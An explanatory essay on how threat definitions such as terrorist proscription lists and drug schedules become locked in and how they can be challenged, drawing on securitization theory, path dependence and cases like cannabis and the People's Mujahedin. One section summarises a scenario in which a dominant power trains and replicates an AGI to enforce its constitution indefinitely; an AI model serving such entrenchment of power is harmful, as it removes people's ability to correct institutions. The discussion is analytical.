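# Keeping threat definitions open to challenge after they are adopted

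## What a threat definition is and what it takes to challenge one

A threat definition determines what a system of defence acts against. It has two layers. The criterion is the general rule for what counts as a threat, and the entries are the particular organisations, people, substances, files or models listed under that rule. Governments keep such definitions for terrorist organisations, people under financial sanctions and controlled drugs. Software companies keep them for malicious files, and regulators have begun to write them for AI models. Early definitions, including poor ones, tend to stay in force because changing them is costly or procedurally difficult. This tendency is called lock-in, and institutions guard against it with measures that range from rights of petition to expiry dates.

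The British list of banned terrorist organisations shows both layers. Under the Terrorism Act 2000, the Home Secretary may ban any organisation that he or she believes is "concerned in terrorism". An organisation meets that test if it commits or takes part in terrorism, prepares for it, promotes or encourages it, or is otherwise involved in it, and a separate section of the Act defines terrorism. That wording is the criterion, and the entries are the names in a schedule at the back of the Act. Belonging to a group on the schedule is a crime. The Home Secretary is the designator, the person or body with power to add an entry to the list, and each group on the list is a listed party.

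The criterion for banning a group and the list of banned groups can change separately. In 2008 the People's Mujahedin of Iran, an Iranian opposition group, came off the British list after seven years and a long legal fight, but the criterion stayed the same. Such a removal is generally called delisting, and British law calls it deproscription. Two years earlier, Parliament had widened the criterion so that promoting terrorism included glorifying it, but left every existing entry in place. Within months ministers used the new wording to ban two more groups. A procedure that gets one group off the list may therefore not help the next group that meets the same criterion, so whether a threat definition is open to challenge has to be answered separately for the entry and the criterion.

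### How an issue becomes a threat

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the best-known account of where threat definitions come from in *Security* (1998). They called the process securitization, which means presenting an issue as an existential threat so that people accept exceptional measures against it. A speaker, often someone in government, claims that a state, a society or some other "referent object" will not survive without immediate action. This claim is only a "securitizing move" until an audience, such as a parliament or the public, accepts it. Acceptance frees the speaker from rules that would otherwise apply, and the exceptional measures follow. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a short guide to the theory, lists environmental, economic, societal and political threats as well as military ones.

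It is unclear how much of this has to happen before an issue counts as securitized. In *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures* (2016), Rita Floyd, a security scholar at the University of Birmingham, points out that the 1998 book is inconsistent. One passage makes emergency action a component of successful securitization, another requires only that the speaker argue the existential threat, and a third lets the audience decide whether securitization succeeds. She also thinks that the usual picture of the exception, in which the executive sets the law aside, fits liberal democracies badly. There the exception mostly consists of new laws, new emergency powers, or existing security machinery applied to a new kind of problem.

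The British list works in this lawful way. When Parliament passed the Act, it accepted the general case for making it a crime to belong to such a group. Ministers who want to add a group still need Parliament's approval, but they only have to argue that the group fits the definition.

The theory also explains why the power to define a threat is political. Wæver's 1995 essay *Securitization and Desecuritization* treats "security" as a speech act, an utterance that itself performs an action, as a promise does. An official who calls a development a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means are needed to block it, and the state and its elites ultimately decide how far that right extends. Wæver writes that "something is a security problem when the elites declare it to be so". He compares trying to force unwanted change on such an elite to playing a game in which the opponent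 can change the rules at any time.

A bomb plot is dangerous whatever anyone calls it, but somebody chooses to treat it as a threat to survival rather than as a crime, and that choice shifts power towards the person who makes it. A party that disputes its place on a threat list faces an opponent who may also help set the criterion for listing.

### Ending a securitization

Desecuritization means returning an issue to ordinary politics and undoing the exceptional measures. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde preferred it as the long-term option. Hansen (2012), in *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, notes that the securitizing speech act has no exact opposite. A minister who declares that something is no longer a threat is still discussing it in terms of threat.

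Hansen sorts the cases that scholars have described into four forms. In stabilization, the parties stop describing an issue in terms of security, although the larger conflict still looms. In replacement, a new threat takes the place of the old one. In rearticulation, the parties resolve the dangers behind the original claim. Silencing takes an issue out of politics altogether and leaves the people at risk unheard. Hansen cites Megan MacKenzie's research on Sierra Leone, where female former fighters missed the funding and attention that male former fighters received.

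A delisting order looks the same whichever of these four has happened. In replacement, the designator removes one name and adds another, while the criterion and its machinery stay the same. Of the four, only rearticulation gives anyone much reason to reopen the criterion. Silencing illustrates that leaving a list can do harm too, when the list also directs help or protection.

Hansen describes how securitization ends, but when it ought to end is a moral question. Floyd proposed a theory of "just securitization" to answer it in *The Morality of Security* (2019). She modelled the theory on the just war tradition, which addresses when war is permissible and how armies may fight it. She argues that exceptional measures need limits partly because they affect people who pose no danger. Her example is Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian electrician whom armed police in London wrongly suspected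 of terrorism and shot dead on his way to work in 2005.

*Symposium introduction*, Floyd's summary for a journal debate about the book, sets five conditions for starting securitization. There must be an objective existential threat. The thing under threat must deserve protection; a political order, for instance, must meet a minimum of its people's basic needs and respect the needs of outsiders. The speaker must sincerely intend to protect it. The expected good must exceed the expected harm, and securitization must have a better chance of success than less harmful options. Meeting all five conditions only makes securitization permissible.

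Ending it, by contrast, is a duty, and three criteria govern how:

1. Timing. A just securitization must end once the original threat, and any new threat related to it, is gone. An unjust one must end immediately.
2. Action. Those who end it should ideally say so in public, and should drop the security language and the security measures at once.
3. Long-term aim. They should also take restorative measures suited to the case, so that the old securitization does not return and a backlash does not start a new one.

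Floyd (2019), in *Just Termination of Securitization*, uses the philosopher David Miller's concept of remedial responsibility to determine who bears the duty. On Miller's account, responsibility for putting a bad situation right falls on those with a relevant connection to it, for example because they caused it, gained from it, or have the means to fix it. For a threat list, this responsibility falls first on the designator, and the account gives the listed party no role. In E-International Relations' *Interview*, Floyd does describe "desecuritization requestors", people who call on the powerful to unmake a securitization, but as she defines them, they have no right to an answer.

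In the same interview, Floyd applied her criteria to Covid-19 in Britain and concluded that the first lockdown, in spring 2020, was probably permissible. Excess deaths were very high, nobody knew the disease's long-term effects, and the early harm from lockdown was comparatively small. But the harm to the economy and to patients with other illnesses grew daily, so measures that were proportionate in April could later become disproportionate. She would not say when that happened. She concluded that those in charge must keep reassessing proportionality for as long as the measures last, so a single hearing at the time of adoption is not enough.

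In the journal debate, the law professor Fiona de Londras raised a harder case for Floyd's theory, a securitization that nobody meant to be temporary. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1373, which obliged every member state to make permanent changes to its criminal law on terrorist financing. Some of the UN bodies that developed around these changes have time-limited mandates, but de Londras observes that the mandates are "always renewed", and she sees no way back. Floyd conceded that a theory confined to exceptional measures does not cover this kind of permanent management. She thought desecuritization would be politically difficult here but possible, perhaps by turning the security agenda towards another real threat (replacement, in Hansen's terms), though she doubted whether that would be morally justifiable.

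### Who judges whether the threat is real

None of Floyd's other four starting conditions can hold without the first, an objective existential threat. The duty to stop also depends on whether that threat has gone, so somebody has to judge whether it exists. In *Beyond Floyd's Just Securitization Theory*, a master's thesis, Rataj (2022) argues that applying the theory takes more knowledge than anyone is likely to have. For threats from other people or states, Floyd's test is to examine an adversary's intentions and capabilities and to compare words with deeds. Rataj responds with the security dilemma, a long-standing problem in international relations. A frightened state and an aggressive one may both build up weapons, so the buildup doesn't show what a state intends. Capabilities are also hard to measure.

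Ian Loader, a criminologist, raised a more practical doubt in his reply to Floyd. People who securitize an issue commonly deny doing so, and may reject her tests as irrelevant to them. They also insist that there is no time, while her tests call for evidence and careful comparison.

Floyd defends her position by arguing that scholars can study how people construct threats without denying that some threats are real, and that only a real threat can justify breaking the rules. The judgement that a threat is real depends on the evidence available at the time, so the speaker need not be infallible. Against Loader, she points out that a fortnight passed between Boris Johnson's first instruction that people with coronavirus symptoms stay at home and the legal start of lockdown, and that some deliberation took place even then. She also notes that although politicians abuse just war principles, these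 principles have given the public a vocabulary for holding leaders to account.

The appeal to evidence is Floyd's best answer because it replaces a question nobody can settle with one people can argue about. Rataj's objection remains strong where the threat depends on hidden intentions, as with a militant group, but is much weaker for a disease or a toxic chemical. Floyd still leaves open who weighs the evidence. She deliberately omits "legitimate authority", the just war condition that only a proper authority may decide, because she wants the theory to cover speakers outside the state. She asks whether moral principles of this kind should become law, enforced by courts. Until they do, whoever designates a threat will often also judge the evidence for it.

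### When leaving a threat off the list is the wrong

Floyd's later chapter *When Is Securitization Morally Required?* (2024) argues that securitization can become obligatory. Actors may choose how to respond to a threat until they have tried less harmful options and seen them fail, after which they must securitize. They can skip trying those options only if they already have evidence that they would fail. A government under missile attack, for example, need not attempt diplomacy first. The test is again what the evidence supports, whatever the actors believe. *States and the Obligation to Securitize* (Floyd 2024) then holds that when these conditions are met, a state has an overriding duty to protect the people on its territory.

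If she is right, a threat definition can wrong people by omission, and a procedure that allows only complaints about inclusion addresses one of the two kinds of error. Under the Terrorism Act, a banned group can apply to leave the list, but someone who thinks ministers have left a dangerous group off it has no equivalent application. This gap is worst when the state's own institutions are part of the danger, because a state is unlikely to list its own police force. Jessica Wolfendale, a philosopher who also replied to Floyd, argued that white supremacy in American policing and health care meets the definition of an existential threat to African Americans.

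### The steps of a challenge

To remove a name from a list, a challenge has to get through seven steps, and failing any one of them defeats it. Moral criteria do not remove a name by themselves.

1. Notice. The people affected must learn that the entry exists, which they may discover only when a bank refuses a payment.
2. Standing, the legal right to bring a challenge. A listed party often has it for its own entry. For the criterion it is harder to come by, since a general rule names nobody.
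3. Access to the reasons. No one can rebut evidence without knowing what it is. Where the evidence is secret, some systems appoint a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who argues for the listed party on material that the party may not see.
4. A forum, meaning some person or body with a duty to consider the challenge, and preferably not the official who made the entry.
5. A burden of proof, the rule that says which side loses when the evidence does not settle the matter. With it goes a standard of proof, which says how strong the evidence must be for the side that bears the burden.
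6. A decision rule. If removal needs everyone's consent, one member can keep an entry on the list against the wishes of all the rest.
7. A remedy that reaches those who enforce the list. A delisted person gains little if banks go on working from last month's copy.

A challenge to the criterion follows the same steps, but it usually goes to a legislature or a rule-making agency. A tribunal that can strike out an entry may have no power over the criterion's wording.

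The main devices against lock-in each work at a different point. A right to petition settles standing, meaning who may ask for a change. If the designator bears the burden of proof, an entry falls when the evidence is evenly balanced. Compulsory adversarial review provides a forum and an opponent for the designator, even when no listed party has come forward. A reversed vote changes the decision rule so that a recommended removal takes effect unless the members agree to block it, as with one of the UN sanctions lists. With an expiry date, the listed party can skip the first two steps, because the entry or power lapses unless somebody renews it. Contestability is the property of a decision system that lets those affected dispute a result and have it reconsidered. In automated systems, it matters most for notice and remedy, because a filter can block people without telling them and other systems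 can copy its mistakes. Plural or rotating drafting bodies act before any of the seven steps, when they write the criterion.

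## How the first definition becomes hard to change

A threat definition can stay in force long after people stop believing the reasons for it. Social scientists usually explain this as path dependence, in which early events narrow later choices. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, complains that the term now covers almost any process where someone can claim to find increasing returns. For threat definitions, it helps to separate the causes, because a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

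### Increasing returns

A choice has increasing returns if it becomes more valuable as more people make it. The economic historian Paul David made the idea famous in 1985 with the example of the QWERTY keyboard. QWERTY dominates the market, although according to the research institute IIASA it is not the most efficient layout. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis later disputed the evidence that any rival was better. Railway gauges are a safer example. According to *Path Dependence*, an EH.net encyclopedia entry, a railway benefits more from a gauge when more of its connecting lines use it.

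Arthur modelled this in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Suppose that half of all buyers prefer technology A and half prefer B, each by 10 points, and that every earlier buyer of a technology adds one point to its value. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order. While sales are close, they all choose their own favourite. Once A leads by more than 10 buyers, even those who prefer B get more value from A, so everyone chooses A from then on. Arthur showed that the winner, which depends on the order of arrival, need not be the efficient technology, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily displace it.

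Statutes, court rulings, training courses and screening programs rely on a threat criterion, and each one that adopts it makes it harder to replace, an effect called increasing returns. Many later British laws borrow the definition of terrorism in the Terrorism Act 2000, so a better definition would have to fit all of them from its first day. In *R v Gul* (2013), the UK Supreme Court accepted that the definition was as broad as it looked but expressed concern about its breadth. Parliament did not narrow it in the decade that followed. Increasing returns may explain this, but ministers' liking for wide powers may explain it equally well. Increasing returns affect the criterion more than the names listed under it, since few institutions depend on any single name.

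Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, argued that self-reinforcing processes are likely to be common in politics, and that some courses of action become almost impossible to reverse. The Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political* (2008) quotes the four features of politics that he used to explain this: its reliance on collective action, its density of institutions, its complexity and opacity, and the chance to use authority to gain more power. The last feature closely fits threat lists, because a ban can take away the money and members that a listed party would need to contest the ban.

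### Veto points and agenda control

Even a definition that nothing depends on can be hard to change if the wrong person controls the proposals. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal model a vote in which one body makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal and the existing rule stays if the voters reject it.

Suppose that, on a scale of strictness from 0 to 10, the typical legislator wants 5 and a security ministry that alone can make proposals wants 9. If the law now stands at 1, the legislator will accept anything up to 9, because 9 is no further from 5 than 1 is. The ministry therefore gets 9, or slightly less. Years later the legislator still wants 5, but the ministry has no reason to propose a change, so the law stays where it is. Agenda control can therefore make a law stricter and keep it that way even if nobody's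 preferences change.

In Britain, only ministers can put an order banning an organisation before Parliament, which must accept or reject it whole. In July 2025 a single order covered the protest group Palestine Action and two violent far-right organisations, so members of Parliament could not vote against one ban without voting against all three.

In *Veto Players* (2002), George Tsebelis extended the analysis to systems with several "veto players", people or bodies that must agree to a change. If one wants strictness 3 and another wants 9, they cannot agree to change any rule between 3 and 9, because every change would leave one of them worse off. Adding a third player who wants 6 makes no difference, but adding one who wants 10 extends that range to 10. On a committee that decides by consensus, every member is a veto player. A criterion often has more veto players than an entry does, since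 changing a statute may require the agreement of two legislative chambers and a president.

### Copies that outlive the original

When Britain delisted the People's Mujahedin of Iran in June 2008, the group stayed on the EU and US terrorist lists. The EU had listed it in 2002 based on the British ban, but in July 2008 EU governments kept it on their list by citing a French criminal investigation instead. An EU court annulled that decision in December, and the EU removed the group in January 2009. The United States, which had listed the group separately in 1997, did not remove it until September 2012.

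Private copies are harder to trace. Many banks screen customers against commercial databases that combine official lists with press reports. HSBC closed the account of Finsbury Park Mosque in London in 2014, and the mosque later discovered that one such database, World-Check, had listed it under terrorism. World-Check's publisher apologised and paid damages in 2017. The mosque had to find the entry and sue over it because a private database has no equivalent of a deproscription procedure.

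Copying also distorts the evidence. A party on four lists looks more dangerous than a party on only one, even if three of the designators just copied the first.

### Uneven blame

An official who removes a group from a list will face an inquiry if the group then kills someone. If the official keeps a harmless group on the list, the harm falls on people few others notice, and no single event exposes the mistake.

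Suppose, for illustration, that an official expects 100 times as much blame for wrongly removing a group from the list as for wrongly refusing to remove it. Removal is then the safer choice for the official only if the chance that the group is dangerous is below about 1 percent. If a wrongful removal actually does ten times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, society would gain from removal whenever that chance is below about 9 percent. Groups whose chance of being dangerous is between about 1 and 9 percent would therefore stay on the list when they should leave it, even if the official is careful and well-meaning.

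A listed party with good lawyers and a sympathetic press can make a wrongful listing embarrassing for officials, but few listed parties have either. Officials also risk blame, though less of it, if they narrow the criterion for listing, because critics can trace a later attack to that change.

### Loss of evidence and silencing

Listing a group as a threat can also make it harder to gather the evidence that would overturn the listing. If a banned group commits no violence for ten years, its supporters will conclude that it was harmless, and the body that banned it will conclude that the ban worked. The lack of violence is consistent with both explanations, so it cannot show which is right. The old intelligence stays on file, and the group cannot build a public record to counter it.

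The law may also punish people who speak for the listed party. The Terrorism Act makes it an offence to invite support for a banned group, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. Prosecutors cannot use what someone does in a formal application to lift the ban as evidence of that offence. People who back the group outside that procedure have no such protection, and police have arrested people for supporting Palestine Action in this way.

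US law prohibits even some peaceful help to listed groups. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the US Supreme Court upheld a ban on "material support" as applied to people who wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, a listed armed group, how to petition the United Nations. The ban covered advocacy coordinated with the group but not independent advocacy. Such laws discourage challenges from the people who know the listed party best. They rarely forbid criticism of the criterion for listing, but a critic who needs examples will have to defend someone on the list.

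### Cannabis in Schedule I

Most of these causes appear in the history of cannabis under American drug law. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules. Schedule I, the strictest, is for drugs with a high potential for abuse, no currently accepted medical use in the United States, and a lack of accepted safety under medical supervision. Congress itself put cannabis in Schedule I. Roger Egeberg, the assistant secretary for health, had advised keeping it there at least until studies already under way were finished, and the Act set up a commission to examine the drug.

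In March 1972 the commission recommended that possession of cannabis for personal use stop being a crime, but President Nixon rejected the advice. Cannabis's entry in the schedules had begun as a stopgap, but nothing in the Act made it lapse. In May the National Organization for the Reform of Marijuana Laws (NORML) petitioned the government to remove cannabis from the schedules or move it to the least restrictive one. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) inherited the petition from its predecessor in 1973, and the courts repeatedly sent it back to the agency for reconsideration.

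| Year | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | The DEA's predecessor refused to accept the petition | Treaty obligations |
| 1975 | The DEA refused it after a court sent it back | No accepted medical use |
| 1979 | The DEA refused it after a health department evaluation | No accepted medical use |
| 1989 | The DEA overruled its own judge, who had recommended Schedule II | Cannabis failed an eight-factor test of accepted medical use |
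| 1992 | The DEA refused again after a court questioned that test | Cannabis failed a new five-part test |
| 2001, 2011, 2016 | The DEA refused later petitions | High potential for abuse and no accepted medical use |

In 1991, an appeals court pointed out that some of the eight factors behind the 1989 refusal, such as general availability of the drug, were close to impossible for a Schedule I drug to satisfy. The five-part test that replaced them still required adequate and well-controlled studies, and until 2021 American researchers could get federally approved cannabis from only one grower, the University of Mississippi. The Schedule I listing therefore restricted the research that petitioners needed to challenge it. A court upheld the new test in 1994, 22 years after NORML filed its petition.

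The classification of cannabis changed after the health department changed its view. In August 2023 the department recommended Schedule III, which covers drugs with an accepted medical use and less potential for abuse. DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026), the order that later acted on this advice, reports that cannabis ranked among the lowest of the drugs compared on measures such as overdose deaths and emergency visits, while heroin, oxycodone and cocaine typically ranked highest. The health department also used a different test for medical use, looking for widespread use by health professionals in state programmes and some credible scientific support. In 2024 the Justice Department's lawyers agreed that the DEA's five-part test was too narrow. Much of the new evidence existed because forty states had legalised medical cannabis despite its federal classification.

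Even then the ordinary procedure stalled. The government proposed the move in May 2024, but the hearings planned for January 2025 never took place, according to NORML's *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026). President Trump ordered action in December 2025, and the FDA Law Blog (2026) reported that in April 2026 he complained that officials were "slow-walking" the change. Days later the acting attorney general moved two kinds of cannabis to Schedule III: products approved by the Food and Drug Administration, and cannabis under a state medical licence. He relied on a clause that lets the government choose a schedule to meet treaty obligations without the usual findings or procedures. The government was thus able to bypass, within four months of Trump's order, a procedure in which petitioners had spent decades. In 1972 it had cited treaty obligations as a reason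 not to consider NORML's petition at all.

All other cannabis remained in Schedule I in late 2026. The DEA held a new hearing that summer on whether to move it too, and the only outside participants it admitted opposed the move. Three of them then won a pause over a report on gaps in the scheduling process by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), a federal watchdog. Hasse (2026), in *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork*, notes that the GAO made no finding about cannabis. The GAO did find that the DEA had sided with the health department in all 84 cases that reached a final decision, which suggests that the department's veto matters most.

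In October the judge refused to reopen the hearing, which had already produced more than 2,500 pages of testimony, but he allowed further written argument. Angell (2026) reported in *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* that the parties had filed their final briefs by 6 November and were awaiting the judge's recommendation. Nebraska, Indiana and Louisiana are also challenging the April order in a federal appeals court through their *Petition for Review* (2026).

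After more than half a century, officials moved part of the cannabis entry by changing how they read "accepted medical use", while Congress left the three-part criterion unchanged. Silencing critics played little part in keeping the entry in place, since campaigners could argue for cannabis freely throughout. The tax effects show a way to limit the harm from copying a definition. The tax code denies business deductions to sellers of drugs in Schedules I and II, and it refers to the schedules instead of keeping its own list. The April order therefore ended that penalty for state-licensed medical sellers without a separate change to tax law.

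### Whether advanced AI could make early choices permanent

The classification of cannabis changed partly because new people took charge and state governments tried other policies. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that advanced AI could remove such sources of change. Past rulers lost control of the future because they died, could not fix the values of their successors, and could not build institutions that reliably carried out their wishes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people do, could remove these limits.

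MacAskill draws on *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. On their definition, a feature of society becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. MacAskill summarises how a dominant power could use AGI to achieve this for a constitution:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcement of it as its goal.
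2. It gives the AGI the means to enforce the constitution, for example by building police and military machines that obey it and prevent anyone from making disloyal ones.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single accident can destroy it.
4. It reloads the original from time to time to check that the working versions, which learn and change, still have the same goal.

He compares the last step to having the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton interpret the US Constitution instead of the Supreme Court. This may be the step that matters most for threat definitions. Officials were able to reclassify cannabis because they read an old phrase in a new way, and an enforcer that always went back to the first reading would prevent that kind of change.

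A regime would not need permanent control at the start. If it could hold power for 10 years and use that time to secure the next 20, it could use those 20 years to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

AI could also strengthen lock-in without a dictator or a plan. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) argues that when AI speeds up work within an existing scientific framework, it makes that framework harder to abandon. Similarly, an AI system could make an existing security criterion easier to enforce, so that any rival looks worse by comparison. This is the mechanism Arthur described, and it requires much less of AI than enforcing a constitution indefinitely.

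The economist Robin Hanson doubted the stronger claim in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his 2022 review of an earlier book by MacAskill. He pointed out that software never dies of old age but still decays and people keep changing it, and that firms and nations outlive their members while their values shift. The periodic check against a stored original answers this objection, provided that the check keeps working and nobody with the power to switch it off wants to. Hanson also thought one power was unlikely to take over the world in the way the argument seemed to need. MacAskill's later essay relies less on such a takeover, since single countries could lock in their own rules and pairs of countries could bind themselves by treaties that AGI enforces.

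Another objection is that even if effects last, no one can tell whether they will be good. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* gives the example of immortal people, who might learn from their mistakes and become far wiser than mortals. This objection weakens the case for trying to steer the distant future. It has less force against keeping threat definitions open, because uncertainty about whether a definition is right is a reason to keep a way to correct it.

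Hanson's most useful warning is that a central power strong enough to stop others from locking in their values might lock in its own. MacAskill himself described a "lock-in paradox", in which society must fix some institutions in place to prevent a more thorough lock-in. A body that reviews threat definitions raises the same problem on a small scale, because someone must be able to challenge that body too.

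The claims about the very long run remain speculative, but the concern about threat definitions does not depend on them. Officials kept cannabis in Schedule I for half a century without AI. Technology that kept a wrong definition in place for twice as long would do serious harm.

### The case for settled definitions

Some resistance to change is useful. Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher, argued in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that rules which change too often fail as law because people cannot guide their conduct by them. Banks have to know whose payments to stop, and police officers have to know which flags are illegal. Constantly reopening definitions also favours those who can afford to keep challenging them, and it takes time from designators who may be facing a new threat.

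These arguments support some kinds of stability better than others. Adding an entry or widening the criterion can make previously lawful conduct a crime, so people need warning. Removing an entry does not criminalize anything, but enforcers must update their systems and may lose a case they have spent years building. Those burdens justify an orderly timetable and a limit on repeat applications that contain nothing new, but they do not justify keeping an entry that has lost its basis. The case for stability is stronger for the criterion than for the entries because more people plan around it, but a wrong criterion also does more damage.

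A device that keeps a threat definition open has to overcome some or all of six causes of lock-in:

1. **Increasing returns.** Laws, training and software come to depend on the criterion, so a device must make change possible before too much depends on it, or lower the cost of switching.
2. **Veto points and agenda control.** Someone other than the designator must be able to force a decision, and one objector should not be able to block it.
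3. **Copying.** Removal must reach those who copied the entry, including private firms and other states.
4. **Uneven blame.** Keeping a wrongful entry must cost the designator something, or the decision must pass to someone who has less to fear from removal.
5. **Loss of evidence.** The outcome must not depend on proof that the entry itself prevents the listed party from producing.
6. **Silencing.** Somebody must be able to argue against the entry, and against the criterion, without risking prosecution.

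## Who may ask for a definition to be changed

A right to petition takes away part of the designator's control over the agenda. Petitioners can make the designator consider a question it would rather avoid, although they do not decide the outcome. The right achieves little if few people hold it or if the designator can fail to reply. The procedures below are ordered from the narrowest standing to the widest.

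| Procedure | Who may ask | What the request must contain | Answer due | If no answer comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US list of foreign terrorist organisations | The listed organisation | Evidence that circumstances have changed enough since the listing | 180 days | The entry stays unless a court orders a decision |
| UK list of banned organisations | The organisation, or anyone the ban affects | Grounds for removal | 90 days | The entry stays unless a court orders a decision |
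| US petition for rulemaking | Any interested person | No general test | A reasonable time | The petitioner may sue over unreasonable delay |
| US endangered species lists | Any interested person | Substantial scientific or commercial information | 90 days for a first finding, 12 months for a full one | The petitioner may sue over the missed deadline |

### From the listed party to any interested person

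Under the U.S. Code's *Aliens and Nationality* (2021), only a listed organisation may petition the secretary of state to revoke its listing as a foreign terrorist organisation. It must wait two years after the listing, and two more after each decision on a petition. If the secretary refuses, the organisation has 30 days to challenge the refusal in the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), the only court that hears these cases. Members and supporters cannot petition, and someone on trial for helping the group may not argue in defence that the listing was invalid.

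To list a group, the secretary of state must find that it is foreign, that it engages in terrorism or retains the capability and intent to do so, and that its activity threatens American nationals or national security. The D.C. Circuit will review the first two findings but not the third, which it regards as a political question. It repeated this position in *People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran v. United States Department of State* (2010).

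British law lets more people ask. The part of the Terrorism Act headed *Proscribed Organisations* (2000) lets the organisation or "any person affected" by the ban apply to have it lifted. If the Home Secretary refuses, the applicant can appeal to the Proscribed Organisations Appeal Commission, a tribunal the Act created. The commission can hear secret evidence, with special advocates arguing for the applicant. It can overturn a refusal only if it finds a legal flaw, such as a misreading of the Act or a conclusion that no reasonable minister could reach. If it then orders removal, the Home Secretary must start the parliamentary procedure for taking the group off the list. The courts long treated this as the proper route for challenging a ban, but in 2025 they let a co-founder of Palestine Action go straight to the High Court.

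Both procedures apply only to entries, but a petition for rulemaking can also seek to change a criterion. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, any interested person may ask a US federal agency to issue, amend or repeal a rule, and in practice agencies accept petitions from anyone. The Act sets no fixed deadline for a response, and the wait can be long. In 1999 a group of organisations petitioned the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, and the agency refused in 2003. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held that judges can review such a refusal, though with great deference to the agency, and that the agency had not given a lawful reason for this one. Fewer people can sue than can petition, because federal courts hear only plaintiffs who can show a concrete injury.

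A petition cannot alter a criterion that Congress put in a statute, because an agency can change only the rules it wrote. The Act also exempts military and foreign affairs functions from the right to petition, and these functions cover much of what governments do about foreign threats.

The most detailed petition procedure is in the Endangered Species Act of 1973, which lets any interested person ask the government to add a species to its lists or remove one. These lists name things to protect, but unlike the law on terrorist lists, the Act lets people challenge an omission and requires the government to answer. Here too, petitions concern entries rather than the definition. The statute sets the five factors that make a species endangered or threatened, and only Congress can change them.

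In Britain, people who want a different criterion for terrorism can do little more than persuade. A petition on Parliament's website gets a government response after 10,000 signatures, and a committee considers it for debate after 100,000. A panel led by a former Lord Chief Justice of Northern Ireland worked for three years on the Bingham Centre's *Report of the Independent Commission on UK Counter-Terrorism Law, Policy and Practice* (2025). The report recommended limiting terrorism to acts intended to coerce, compel or subvert a government or international governmental organisation. The present law also covers acts designed only to influence one. Damage to property would count only if it seriously endangered life, public safety or national security, or involved arson, explosives or firearms. The panel had no right to a decision about the definition, although even a single supporter of a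 banned group has a right to a decision about that group within 90 days.

### The People's Mujahedin on three lists

Britain removed the People's Mujahedin of Iran from its terrorist list in 2008, followed by the EU in 2009 and the United States in 2012. The group had made much the same claim to all three, that it had given up violence in 2001, so the different dates show how much the procedures mattered.

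When Britain banned the group in March 2001, the Home Secretary accepted that it had no presence in Britain and posed no specific threat there. He based the ban on the scale of the group's attacks and the need to support other countries against terrorism. The group applied to have the ban lifted in June 2001 and March 2003, and ministers refused both times. It then dropped its appeal, which its supporters called a protest against the bombing of its bases in Iraq. A solicitor sympathetic to the group later described the appeal process as "effectively a charade".

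Under the American rule on standing, the British challenge would have ended there unless the group revived it. Instead, 16 members of the House of Commons and 19 members of the House of Lords applied in June 2006. They said the ban affected them because they wanted to speak at meetings in support of the group and invite donations to it, which were both crimes under the Terrorism Act. The ban's penalties therefore gave them standing. A ban that outlaws more conduct affects more people, so more people have the right to contest it.

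The minister refused again, because the group had never clearly renounced terrorism and might return to it. The Proscribed Organisations Appeal Commission allowed the parliamentarians' appeal in *Lord Alton of Liverpool & Others v Secretary of State* (2007). It doubted the group's candour, remarking that "nothing is quite what it seems", and accepted that ministers could disbelieve the group's account of its decision to disarm. But American forces had taken the group's weapons in 2003, and the commission saw no evidence that the group had tried to replace them or train anyone to fight. It concluded that no reasonable minister could have believed the group was still concerned in terrorism.

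The government tried to appeal and lost. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v Lord Alton of Liverpool* (2008), the Court of Appeal interpreted the vaguest part of the criterion, "otherwise concerned in terrorism". A group that stops its attacks for tactical reasons but keeps its military capacity for later use still meets the criterion. A group does not meet it if it has no such capacity and is taking no steps to acquire it or to promote terrorism, even if its leaders might return to violence one day. The judges also read the secret evidence and found that it strengthened the case for removal.

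So a challenge to one entry changed how ministers had to read the criterion for every group, although Parliament's wording stayed the same. Later applicants could still fail. In 2020 the commission found a flaw in the Home Secretary's refusal to lift the ban on the Tamil Tigers, a defeated Sri Lankan armed group, but sent the decision back to her instead of ordering removal. She refused again, and in 2024 the commission upheld that refusal.

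The EU's Council, in which member governments meet, could list a group and freeze its funds only if a competent national authority had already taken a decision about it. For the People's Mujahedin, the Council relied on the British ban. An EU court first annulled the listing in December 2006 because the Council had given the group neither adequate reasons nor a fair hearing. The Council then sent the group its reasons and part of the file, considered its reply, and kept it on the list. The Court of First Instance (2008) upheld that new decision because the British ban was still in force when the Council made it.

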